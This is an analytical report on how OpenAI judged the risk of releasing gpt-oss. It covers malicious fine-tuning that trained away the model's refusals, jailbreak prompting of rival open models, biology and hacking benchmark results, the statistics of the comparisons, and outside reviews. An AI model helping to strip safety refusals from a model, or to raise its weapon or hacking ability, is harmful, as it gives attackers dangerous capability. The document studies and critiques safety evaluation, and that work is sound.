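OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, cover three categories. In biology and chemistry, a model rates as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could get without it. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In AI self-improvement, a model is High if it would be as useful to every OpenAI researcher as a very good mid-career engineer working as their assistant.

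OpenAI can still deploy a model rated High if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For a closed model, these can include filters, monitoring and bans on abusive users. None of them would work on downloaded weights, so a High rating would have nearly ruled out releasing gpt-oss.

Less than three weeks earlier, on 17 July 2025, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent, a closed system that can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold. A company gives up much less by taking this precaution with a closed product, which it can still sell with filters in place, than with an open model, which it would probably have to withhold. Companies therefore have a stronger incentive to judge a model to be below the threshold when the evidence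 is uncertain and they plan to release the weights.

Nobody can safely test directly whether a model meets the definition of High in biology, because that would mean asking novices to make a weapon. OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds", which are mostly scores that human experts achieve on written tests. For example, a model that scores below experts on a test of laboratory troubleshooting probably can't talk a novice through the failures that happen in real laboratory work.

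To test self-improvement, OpenAI used the model without adding malicious training, because its normal training had already included many software and research tasks. The tests required the model to fix real software problems, reproduce code changes by OpenAI's staff and replicate published AI research. The gpt-oss models didn't beat o3 or the smaller o4-mini on any of these tests.

### Training the model as an attacker would

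OpenAI calls its method malicious fine-tuning (MFT). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes a technically skilled attacker who can collect data on a harmful subject and spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The last assumption makes sense because an attacker who could train an equivalent model wouldn't need gpt-oss.

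Few criminals fit this description, but one capable team can modify a model and republish it for less skilled people to use, as Tse and colleagues pointed out about safeguards. The assumed attacker therefore represents the most skilled person who might modify the model.

In the first of two training stages, OpenAI removed the model's refusals by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and the training strengthens those that earn a reward. OpenAI rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests. This produced a helpful-only model, like the version of Llama that Meta had tested.

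OpenAI then made separate versions for biology and hacking. It trained the biology version to search the web while reasoning and to work with specialist material, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It trained the hacking version on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI tried much harder to find the limits of gpt-oss than Meta did in its hacking tests of Llama 3. It used the training systems behind its own leading models. Most attackers have nothing as good, so its estimate could overstate what a typical attacker can do with the model.

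OpenAI's estimate could also be too low for the best attackers. OpenAI acknowledges that the data it used to train the model for the test was fairly small and patchy. The hacking data, for instance, included many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The model also worked with simple tools, although other researchers have got better results by dividing a task among several AI agents. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's original training data, and it didn't try training the model further on similar material, as an attacker could. "Worst case" in the paper's title therefore means the worst that OpenAI could produce with one well-resourced approach.

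OpenAI showed a draft of the method to three outside reviewers, who together made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. One reviewer, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed only the method, not whether OpenAI should release the weights.

### What OpenAI compared gpt-oss with

The comparison needed different baselines for the absolute and relative claims.

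| Baseline | What it is | What OpenAI used it for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open-weight model, updated in May 2025 | The main open baseline at the start |
| Kimi K2 | Open-weight model from Moonshot AI | Added during the assessment |
| Qwen3 Thinking | Open-weight model from Alibaba | Added during the assessment |
| Perplexity Deep Research | Commercial research tool built on R1 | A stand-in for R1 with web browsing |
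| o3 | Closed OpenAI model | A ceiling, because OpenAI had already judged it below High |
| Human experts | Mostly scientists with PhDs | The indicative thresholds in biology |

Only the open-weight models show what an attacker could already download. Perplexity's tool is a closed service, but it helps estimate what someone could do by connecting R1 to the web.

The comparison with o3 has a different purpose. An attacker can't download o3 or train away its refusals, so its existence doesn't make gpt-oss redundant. OpenAI used it as a measuring stick. If gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, and o3 is below High, then gpt-oss is below High as well:

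capability of gpt-oss ≤ capability of o3 < High.

For the relative claims discussed so far, nobody had established that the baseline itself was below a threshold. OpenAI, by contrast, had tested o3 under its own framework. It could also remove o3's refusals for the biology comparison, which it couldn't do with another company's closed model. The argument still holds only if the earlier verdict on o3 was correct and the tests measure the abilities that matter.

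SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that OpenAI had engaged as an outside tester, compared gpt-oss with R1-0528 because R1-0528 was the strongest open model available at the time. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still working, and OpenAI ran its own tests on them. It was right to add them, because a claim about what a new model adds should reflect what people can already get on the day of release.

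OpenAI gave the open-weight models neither browsing nor malicious fine-tuning, so the comparison with gpt-oss was uneven.

### Results in biology

OpenAI ran four main biology tests of its own. The table gives the scores in per cent, with the expert scores OpenAI used for comparison.

| Model | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
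| With refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| With refusals removed and browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| With refusals removed, browsing and biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3 with refusals removed and browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
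| Human experts | 63 (80th percentile) | about 20 | 54 (80th percentile) | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

**Tacit Knowledge** is a multiple-choice test about things scientists usually learn through practice or from colleagues. OpenAI wrote it with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents, and never published the questions. The fully trained gpt-oss scored only about one point higher than Kimi K2. Every model scored higher than the 80th-percentile expert, but none reached 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

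**Gryphon Free Response** is a set of questions requiring long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release of the agent. A language model marks the answers against a detailed guide. As released, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. With full malicious training it scored 71.5%, but R1 and Qwen3 both scored higher than it and o3, even without browsing or extra training.

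This is the strongest result for OpenAI's relative claim, but it isn't very comforting. Of the four tests, this one is closest to actual misuse, and with refusals removed, all the models scored more than three times OpenAI's rough estimate for experts. OpenAI concluded that they all seemed able to compile information on every stage of the process. It evidently didn't consider this enough for a High rating, presumably because writing an accurate answer is easier than guiding somebody through the work.

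In **ProtocolQA**, the model is given a published laboratory protocol with a serious error in it and a description of what went wrong, and must say how to fix the procedure. OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, which are harder to guess. The fully trained gpt-oss scored 4.4 percentage points higher than R1, the best open baseline. That is about five more correct answers, and the lead could easily be noise. gpt-oss scored four points lower after training to remove its refusals, although it had never refused these questions. The training may have slightly damaged its abilities, but the drop may well have been random. Every model did worse than the median expert, who scored 42%.

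**TroubleshootingBench** tests a similar skill to ProtocolQA but avoids published protocols, which a model may have seen during training. OpenAI created it during the assessment, after its reviewers raised this problem. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, then described mistakes that might occur. The models and twelve experts with PhDs answered one question about each procedure.

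The fully trained gpt-oss scored 25.7%, and OpenAI found it significantly better than the open baselines, the best of which scored 18.4%. The difference is only about four questions out of 52. The model already scored 23.0% as released, so an attacker would get most of this advantage without adding browsing or extra training.

The relative claim is weaker than the number of ties suggests. Open models matched gpt-oss on tests of knowing things and writing them down, where AI had already overtaken most experts, but not on TroubleshootingBench, where experts were still ahead. This difference matters because OpenAI based its finding that gpt-oss was below High largely on the model's failure to meet the thresholds for debugging protocols. One reviewer had recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it represents real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it as a required part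 of the assessment, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap.

If troubleshooting is the main obstacle for novices, gpt-oss improved modestly on existing open models in the area that mattered most. It still answered only 25.7% of the questions correctly, more than ten points below the expert threshold, so a novice relying on it would often get bad advice.

The fully trained gpt-oss trailed o3 by roughly one point or less on Tacit Knowledge and Gryphon Free Response, but by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench. The argument that gpt-oss is below High because o3 is below High therefore has a comfortable margin on the troubleshooting tests but almost none on the knowledge tests.

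The last stage of the malicious training, extra biology training, added only 0.3 to 4.6 points compared with a version that had no refusals and could browse the web. This suggests that an attacker can get most of the capability OpenAI measured by removing the refusals and giving the model a web browser, without a specialist biology dataset.

### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio ran four more tests. Three covered virology, human pathogens and molecular biology, and the fourth, World-Class Biology, has 70 open questions that require expertise few people have. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored lower on the virology test than Perplexity Deep Research, which stood in for R1 with browsing, but about 3 to 5 points higher on the other three.

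This comparison is better than one with R1 alone because both systems could search the web, and it comes from outside OpenAI. But Perplexity built its tool for general research, so someone who adapted R1 to biology might get better results from R1. SecureBio also gave the models long design problems and tasks for AI agents, and had people probe the models by hand. It found that gpt-oss generally did better than R1 but was less reliable and less thorough than o3.

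SecureBio hadn't tested Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after its assessment. OpenAI reported that its own follow-up tests confirmed both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. It relied on these results in concluding that the release would not significantly advance open models.

The four tests in the table only partly support this. On Tacit Knowledge, the release of Kimi K2 reduced gpt-oss's lead over the best open model from 7.0 points to 1.1. On Gryphon Free Response, R1 was already ahead of gpt-oss. On ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, R1 remained the best of the open baselines, so the two newer models did not change the gap, and gpt-oss kept its lead on TroubleshootingBench.

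### Results in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, not with other open-weight models. It tested the version of o3 available to customers because that version refused only 0.7% of the time. This comparison can show whether gpt-oss was less capable than o3, but not whether gpt-oss was the most capable hacking model that anyone could download.

The capture-the-flag challenges were for high-school students, university students or professionals. OpenAI had fine-tuned the hacking version of gpt-oss on the high-school and university challenges, so it compared that version with o3 only on the professional ones. A model got credit for a challenge if it solved it at least once in 12 attempts. The hacking version scored three percentage points lower than o3. The fine-tuning seemed to have helped a little, but the improvement was within the margin of error.

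The researchers had several explanations for this. The original model didn't refuse these challenges, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access didn't help much either, because OpenAI had blocked sites that contained solutions and the model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. Browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

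OpenAI also tried other ways to raise the scores, such as training on successful solutions and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four points. Letting the model try again works better, but slowly. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded group searching for flaws in software on its own machines might accept that many attempts, but somebody attacking a live network would probably set off alarms long before then.

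The other test used five "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where the model must plan and complete a whole attack. Four were relatively easy and one was of medium difficulty. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed a single attack without hints. (OpenAI's documents disagree about what happened with hints. According to the model card, no model solved a scenario even then, but the paper reports 0% only for attempts without hints.)

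The cyber ranges provide the best evidence in this part of the assessment because they resemble real attacks more closely than isolated puzzles do, and because consistent failure on them supports an absolute claim regardless of how other models perform. The failures don't settle the marginal question of whether gpt-oss adds to what existing models offer, since a model that can't complete an attack can still help a human hacker with parts of one. OpenAI seems to have considered the absolute evidence strong enough on its own.

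### How OpenAI described its conclusion

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews such assessments, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after malicious fine-tuning. The group's stated conclusion did not cover how the model compared with other open models. OpenAI reported the comparison of biological capabilities in the model card as its own finding.

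In the card's introduction, OpenAI wrote that "the answer is no" because existing open models came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most evaluations. Later in the card, it was more cautious and called a significant advance "unlikely". It acknowledged that gpt-oss scored highest on some of the biology tests, but added that no open model was consistently the best.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* states in its abstract that gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities" but doesn't substantially advance the frontier. This is the most careful and accurate of OpenAI's summaries because it allows for the result on TroubleshootingBench. The assessment does not prove that gpt-oss added nothing.

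All these conclusions depend on words like "significantly" and "substantially", which OpenAI didn't define numerically. A reader can't tell whether a lead of 7 points on TroubleshootingBench was close to the limit, or whether 15 points would have stopped the release. The card also doesn't explain what OpenAI would have done if gpt-oss had been a large advance over other open models. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for High models, but gpt-oss was below High, so OpenAI would have had to decide whether such an advance was a reason not to release it.

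The comparison with open models was therefore secondary. OpenAI's formal case for release was that gpt-oss stayed below High even in an attacker's hands, and it could have made that case without testing R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3. In the paper, OpenAI based its belief that the marginal risk was small on both the model's absolute capability level and how it compared with other open models. It also cautioned that the results were noisy and that developers should consider absolute risk too, since a series of small advances could eventually reach High.

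The wording later shifted towards the relative claim. In August 2025, the abstract ended with the statement that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* instead concludes that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss is limited. Test scores alone are weaker support for this claim about harm in the world than for the original statement, which described one input into a company's decision.

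## Was gpt-oss compared fairly with DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3?

No, but most of the unfairness made gpt-oss look further ahead of the other models than it was. This bias worked against OpenAI's case, since it wanted to show that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download.

The comparison also had more serious weaknesses. OpenAI did not compare gpt-oss with any other open-weight model at hacking, and when it summarized the biology results, it allowed the rival that matched gpt-oss to differ from test to test. Some of the tests were too small to show that two models were equal. OpenAI also did so little to bring out the rivals' abilities that the comparison did not show how dangerous those models could be.

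### Unequal preparation

OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave it a browser, but did neither for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3. When these models refused dangerous questions, OpenAI used jailbreak prompts and kept sampling until they answered. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI acknowledges that it underestimated what these models could do in the worst case, and explains that it couldn't maliciously fine-tune every comparison model.

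The training may also have raised gpt-oss's scores more than it raised the model's real ability. Early experiments showed the model was furthest behind experts at debugging laboratory protocols. OpenAI therefore had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them, a task very close to what ProtocolQA tests. The training data also included a dataset on tacit knowledge made with Gryphon Scientific, which had helped write two of the tests.

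The table gives a crude estimate of how much unequal preparation affected the comparison. It adds the points gpt-oss gained from the browser and the biology training to the best open rival's score on each test, assuming the rival would have gained as much.

| Test | Points gpt-oss gained | Best rival as tested | Best rival with the same gain | Fully trained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 8.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 83.3 | 75.7 |
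| Gryphon Free Response | 9.0 | 76.8 (Qwen3) | 85.8 | 71.5 |
| ProtocolQA | 5.7 | 23.8 (R1) | 29.5 | 28.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 2.0 | 18.4 (R1) | 20.4 | 25.7 |

The fourth column is illustrative, because gains on one model may not carry over to another. If they did, gpt-oss would lose its lead on ProtocolQA, and its lead on TroubleshootingBench would shrink. Kimi K2 would also score above 80% on Tacit Knowledge, a level no model reached in OpenAI's tests.

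The opposite approach is to take the extra help away from gpt-oss. With its refusals removed but no browser or biology training, gpt-oss scored lower than R1 on every test except TroubleshootingBench, where it led by 5.3 points. The released version, which still had its refusals, also led R1 on ProtocolQA, by 2.7 points. Unequal preparation can therefore explain much of gpt-oss's apparent advantage on the other tests, but not on TroubleshootingBench.

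### Which way the bias runs

The effect of unequal preparation can be written as a sum:

measured lead = true lead + ability missed in the rival − ability missed in gpt-oss.

The true lead of gpt-oss over another model is the lead testers would measure if they got the most out of both. OpenAI put a lot of effort into gpt-oss and very little into the other models, so it probably missed more of their capability. If so, the measured lead is too large, and a small measured lead is good evidence that the true lead is small or even negative. OpenAI similarly argues in the paper that a model that outperformed gpt-oss was probably more capable, because most differences in the setup favoured gpt-oss. R1 and Qwen3 both outperformed it on Gryphon Free Response.

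OpenAI could have missed an ability in gpt-oss too, for instance because an attacker might add back the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out. To see whether the filtering mattered, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had seen about twice as much biology-related data. With their refusals removed, the two did about equally well on biology. OpenAI also had several copies of gpt-oss answer each question and took the most common answer, but this didn't raise the scores. These results make a large hidden ability less likely, though they don't rule out that an attacker with better data or tools could get more out of the model.

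So the bias mostly supports OpenAI's relative claim, but the comparison doesn't show how capable the public models are. R1 might have reached OpenAI's High threshold if it had been given the same training as gpt-oss. That possibility didn't affect OpenAI's decision, because OpenAI had separate evidence that gpt-oss was below High. A developer that copied only the comparison would lack such evidence and could release a model above the threshold without knowing it.

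OpenAI could have learned much more from the comparison without fine-tuning every rival. Most of gpt-oss's improvement came from removing its refusals and letting it browse, so giving R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 a browser would have been a useful start. SecureBio's results, reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, give an idea of how much this might have helped. On World-Class Biology, R1 scored about 27% by itself, while Perplexity Deep Research, the stand-in for R1 with browsing, scored about 43%.

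OpenAI relied on a news article and posts by Perplexity's chief executive, all from January and February 2025, to infer that Perplexity's tool ran on R1. But the version of R1 that OpenAI used as its baseline came out in May, so these sources can't establish that SecureBio tested the same R1 with and without a browser.

### A different rival for each test

OpenAI summarised the biology comparison by writing that, on most evaluations, "one or more existing open models" came near the fine-tuned gpt-oss. This can be true even if no single model came near it throughout. Kimi K2 was the closest rival on Tacit Knowledge, Qwen3 had the highest score on Gryphon Free Response, and R1 was the best of the three on the two troubleshooting tests. Each of the three trailed the fine-tuned gpt-oss by at least seven points on two of the four tests.

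Combining the three rival models into one baseline is reasonable if the attacker is skilled, because they could download all three and use each for what it does best. It is less reasonable for novices, whom OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about, because they would have to know which model to trust with which question and find the hardware to run them.

Choosing the best rival after seeing the results also tends to overstate that rival's ability. If three equally capable models take a noisy test and their errors are independent, the highest score will on average exceed their true ability by about 0.85 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance error in a score). On 52 questions, with models that get about 20% right, that is almost five percentage points. Adding more rivals therefore makes a match more likely even if none of them is better than the first. This bias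 favours OpenAI's conclusion, unlike the bias from unequal preparation. OpenAI could have avoided it by naming one rival, or one fixed combination, before running the tests.

OpenAI also made a weaker claim in the body of the paper. It compared the rivals with gpt-oss as released, without browsing, and found that on most tests one of them scored "at or near" it. This is a more even comparison between models, but attackers will modify gpt-oss, so the claim about the fine-tuned version is the one that matters for a release decision.

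### The missing comparisons

SecureBio had tested only one of the three comparison models, R1, so all the evidence on Kimi K2 and Qwen3 comes from OpenAI. SecureBio's four benchmarks were automated and both models could be downloaded, so running the benchmarks on them should have taken far less work than the malicious fine-tuning did.

Those results couldn't have made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance, since adding a model to the comparison can't lower the best public score. They might have helped OpenAI, and they would have shown whether Kimi K2 and Qwen3 did as well on questions that OpenAI hadn't chosen.

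OpenAI overstated gpt-oss's lead over R1, which made its own case for release look weaker than it was. It reported that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored "on average" about 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with browsing on SecureBio's tests. The average lead was only about one point when the virology test is included, because gpt-oss scored about eight points lower than R1 on that test.

The lack of open-weight baselines in cybersecurity is harder to justify. One question OpenAI set out to answer was whether gpt-oss would push the frontier of biological and cyber capabilities, but it used only o3 as a baseline for hacking. Its reason was that even the most capable released models were well below High in cybersecurity, whereas it was already treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology.

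This is a good reason to worry less about the threshold, but it doesn't answer the question about the frontier. The hacking version of gpt-oss nearly matched o3 on the professional challenges. The release would have considerably improved what attackers could run in private if no open-weight model was close to o3, but would have changed very little if R1 or Qwen3 was already level with it. OpenAI concluded that the marginal risk of the release was small, but published nothing that would show which was the case.

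### Why "within noise" doesn't mean "equal"

OpenAI describes the fine-tuned gpt-oss as "within noise" of all three rivals on Gryphon Free Response, meaning that the score differences were small enough to have arisen by chance. Readers can easily mistake this for the much stronger claim that the models are equally capable.

Suppose two models each answer 52 independent questions, the number in TroubleshootingBench, and each has about a 50% chance of getting any question right. The standard error of one model's score is

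√(0.5 × 0.5 / 52) ≈ 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points.

The difference between the two scores contains the chance errors of both, so its standard error is larger:

√2 × 6.9 ≈ 9.8 points.

A 95% confidence interval, the usual range of plausible values, extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 19 points. If both models get 26 questions right, the result is still compatible with one being 19 points better. A test this small will usually miss differences that matter. If one model really is ten points better, the test will show a statistically significant difference only about one time in six.

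A developer who wants to report a tie has an incentive to use small tests, because they produce wide intervals that make it easier to describe any two models as within noise. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its list of limitations. It warns that some intervals are several percentage points wide, which makes it hard to "definitively conclude if two models are comparable".

gpt-oss scored 25.7% against 18.4% on the one biology test, of 52 questions, where OpenAI found it significantly better. The same simple arithmetic gives a standard error of about eight points for the difference, which is larger than the lead, so the lead may not be significant. OpenAI may well have used a more sensitive method. Neither score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, so OpenAI probably averaged several attempts at each question or gave partial credit.

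Averaging several attempts reduces the effect of chance on a model's answers, but not on which questions are in the test. OpenAI calculated its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeated random samples from the results to see how much the score varies. For the biology tests, it doesn't say whether it resampled the questions, the attempts or both. If it resampled only the attempts, it showed that gpt-oss does better on these 52 questions, but this is weaker evidence that gpt-oss is better at laboratory troubleshooting in general.

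For the hacking challenges, a footnote explains how OpenAI calculated the intervals. OpenAI resampled the model's attempts at each challenge but kept the set of challenges fixed, so the intervals don't reflect how the model might do on other challenges. It also labelled the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile a 95% interval, though that range covers only 90% of the resampled scores. A real 95% interval would be roughly a fifth wider.

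### What would show that two models are equal

To show that gpt-oss was no real advance, OpenAI needed to rule out a lead large enough to matter. That requires setting an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest difference in score at which two models still count as equally capable. If the margin is five points, the new model passes when the upper end of the plausible range for its lead is below five. The lower end doesn't matter, because being worse than the public models is no reason to withhold a model.

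The table shows four invented results with a margin of five points.

| Lead of the new model | 95% interval | Significantly better? | Shown to be less than 5 points ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −18 to +20 | No | No |
| 1 point | −2 to +4 | No | Yes |
| 3 points | +2 to +4 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 points | +4 to +10 | Yes | No |

The results in the first two rows are both within noise, but only the second supports a release. The third row shows that a model can be significantly better and still pass, if its lead is reliably small.

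The 19-point interval in the example is far too wide for any useful margin, but there are two good ways to narrow it. One is to compare the models question by question. Some questions are hard for every model, and an ordinary comparison of averages counts that variation as noise. In a paired comparison, only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong add noise. If two equally capable models have different results on 20% of the questions, the interval shrinks from 19 points to 12. OpenAI gave all the models the same questions, so it had the data to do this.

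The other way is to ask more questions. OpenAI already had 156, because the scientists who supplied TroubleshootingBench's 52 protocols had written three questions about each. OpenAI used only one per protocol so that it could compare the models with human experts, who had answered that smaller set. It could have used all 156 to compare the models with one another.

| Design, for two equal models near 50% | 95% interval for the difference |
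|---|---|
| 52 questions, unpaired | ±19 points |
| 52 questions, paired, 20% disagreement | ±12 points |
| 156 questions, paired, 20% disagreement | ±7 points |
| 307 questions, paired, 20% disagreement | ±5 points |
| 768 questions, unpaired | ±5 points |

The third row slightly understates the uncertainty for TroubleshootingBench, since three questions about the same protocol aren't fully independent. Even so, OpenAI could have cut the uncertainty by more than half with questions it already had.

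Choosing the margin is harder, and statistics can't determine it. One option is to define it relative to the danger threshold. On TroubleshootingBench, the best open rival scored 18 points below the expert score that OpenAI used as its indicative threshold, and the fully trained gpt-oss scored 7.3 points above that rival. Taken at face value, these scores mean gpt-oss closed about two-fifths of the gap between the rival and the threshold. The same gain sounds smaller as 7.3 points than as two-fifths of the gap, so a developer that sets the margin after seeing the scores can pick whichever description it prefers.

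### What METR checked

In October 2025, METR published an account of its review of the malicious fine-tuning. It had set out to help determine whether an attacker could train gpt-oss past OpenAI's thresholds, which is the absolute question. METR reviewed only the method, so its involvement was not an endorsement of the release or of the comparison with other open models.

OpenAI set narrow limits on the review. Recommendations had to address catastrophic risk, focus on additional tests or ways to bring out dangerous capabilities, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Before making its recommendations, METR saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and transcripts from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. The draft's preliminary results were also for o4-mini rather than gpt-oss.

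METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It reports making one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but the removed reference concerned OpenAI's criteria for rating a model High, which are the subject of METR's main remaining complaint.

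METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. METR writes that OpenAI's model card indicates OpenAI adopted nine of the 17, but METR's table adds up to eight. The card itself gives only combined figures for all the outside reviewers. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of seven recommendations on bringing out the model's abilities, but only two of six on additional tests.

METR had asked OpenAI to check ProtocolQA, and an earlier version of the test turned out to overestimate performance. OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. METR concentrated on ProtocolQA because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using at the time, so a flaw in that test could have changed whether a model appeared to be below the High threshold. The practice set of deliberately broken protocols also followed a METR recommendation.

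METR counted five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented, all except its request for clear criteria for High. OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process" that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR suggested that companies could at least show concrete thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each round of testing.

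That would be a real improvement. Companies should do the same for the relative claim, for which OpenAI published no number either. None of METR's six urgent recommendations covered how OpenAI tested R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3, so the most detailed public review of the work largely did not address the unequal preparation.

METR was also not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gives the example of a biology start-up that substantially retrains gpt-oss for legitimate work and publishes the result, which attackers without much money could then train further.

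### Objections from other reviewers

The other two reviewers before the release were SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws. OpenAI lists three urgent recommendations that it rejected, but doesn't say which reviewers made them. One was the proposal to drop ProtocolQA, and another was to have the models make several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best. OpenAI replied that it had tried this in part and expected little further gain, which is plausible because similar methods had helped gpt-oss little at hacking.

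The third concerned what the baseline should be. An attacker can use a stronger closed model for the questions it will answer and an open model for the rest. The reviewer wanted OpenAI to measure this combination by scoring the closed models' refusals as zero and then filling in those answers from a model that doesn't refuse. Even if gpt-oss is worse than o3 overall, its value to such an attacker depends on how well it answers the questions the closed models refuse.

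OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the questions in its tests, because most were about harmless science. An open model would therefore have had few refused questions to answer, and the result would have revealed little about real attacks. This is a fair answer for three of the four biology tests, but OpenAI itself described Gryphon Free Response as an exception, so it could have tried the idea there. The result would probably have supported the release, since R1 and Qwen3 did at least as well as gpt-oss on that test and could have answered the same refused questions.

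The paper later went through peer review and appeared at ICLR 2026. After a security incident that year, ICLR froze the discussion among reviewers, restored their reviews and scores to what they were before the discussion period, and assigned every paper a new area chair, the person who weighs the reviews. The new chairs read the authors' comments, but the restored scores don't reflect any change of mind during the discussion, so they are poor evidence of whether a paper's authors had answered the reviewers' objections.

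## Which other developers made the comparison, and which released without it?

Thinking Machines, the US company run by Mira Murati, relied on the comparison more heavily than OpenAI had. It published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 after judging that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. A month later, the Chinese developer Z.AI published hacking scores for its new model, GLM-5.3, alongside those of rival models. GLM-5.3 scored much higher than earlier open-weight models on the harder tests. Z.AI held the weights back for two weeks, then released them.

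Few developers have reported testing what an attacker could make their models do by modifying the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* covers the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, and only OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss described such tests.

In the table, "not checked" leaves open whether the developer did the work or published it.

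| Release | Date | Baselines named for dangerous abilities | Equal elicitation | Fixed danger threshold | Outside testing or review | Attacker-style training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2, Qwen3, o3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Muse Spark (Meta, closed weights) | April 2026 | Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and others | In part | Yes | In part | Refusals only |
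| Inkling and Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines) | 15 and 30 July 2026 | None | Not stated | None reported | Yes | Refusals only |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | 14 August 2026, weights two weeks later | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and others, for hacking | In part | None reported | Yes, by security partners | None reported |
| Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, GLM-4.5, Nemotron-Nano | 2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | None reported |
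| Gemma 4, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Mistral Large 4 (weights due 27 October 2026), open Grok weights, later DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiMo models | 2025–2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

### When a comparison is an argument about safety

Developers of open-weight models often compare their models with one another's, mostly to attract users. NVIDIA's technical report on Nemotron 3 Ultra compares the model's accuracy and speed with those of GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5. When Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, The Decoder reported that the 31-billion-parameter version scored 85.7% on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 85.8%.

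That near-tie would be a poor safety argument. Scientific reasoning is useful for making weapons, but GPQA Diamond doesn't test whether a model can guide a novice through dangerous work. Developers also want to win performance comparisons, which gives them a reason to get the most out of their models, whereas in a safety comparison they want a tie. Readers can therefore use performance comparisons to check safety claims. If a company advertises a big lead at coding but claims its model adds nothing to the hacking ability of existing models, it should explain why the lead doesn't carry over.

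A developer may also include an open-weight model in a safety test for purely practical reasons. Closed models often refuse dangerous questions, and a developer can't load them onto its own isolated computers. Meta did this with open-weight models for its weapons tests of Muse Spark. The comparison is an argument from marginal risk only if the developer cites the other model's abilities as a reason to worry less about its own model.

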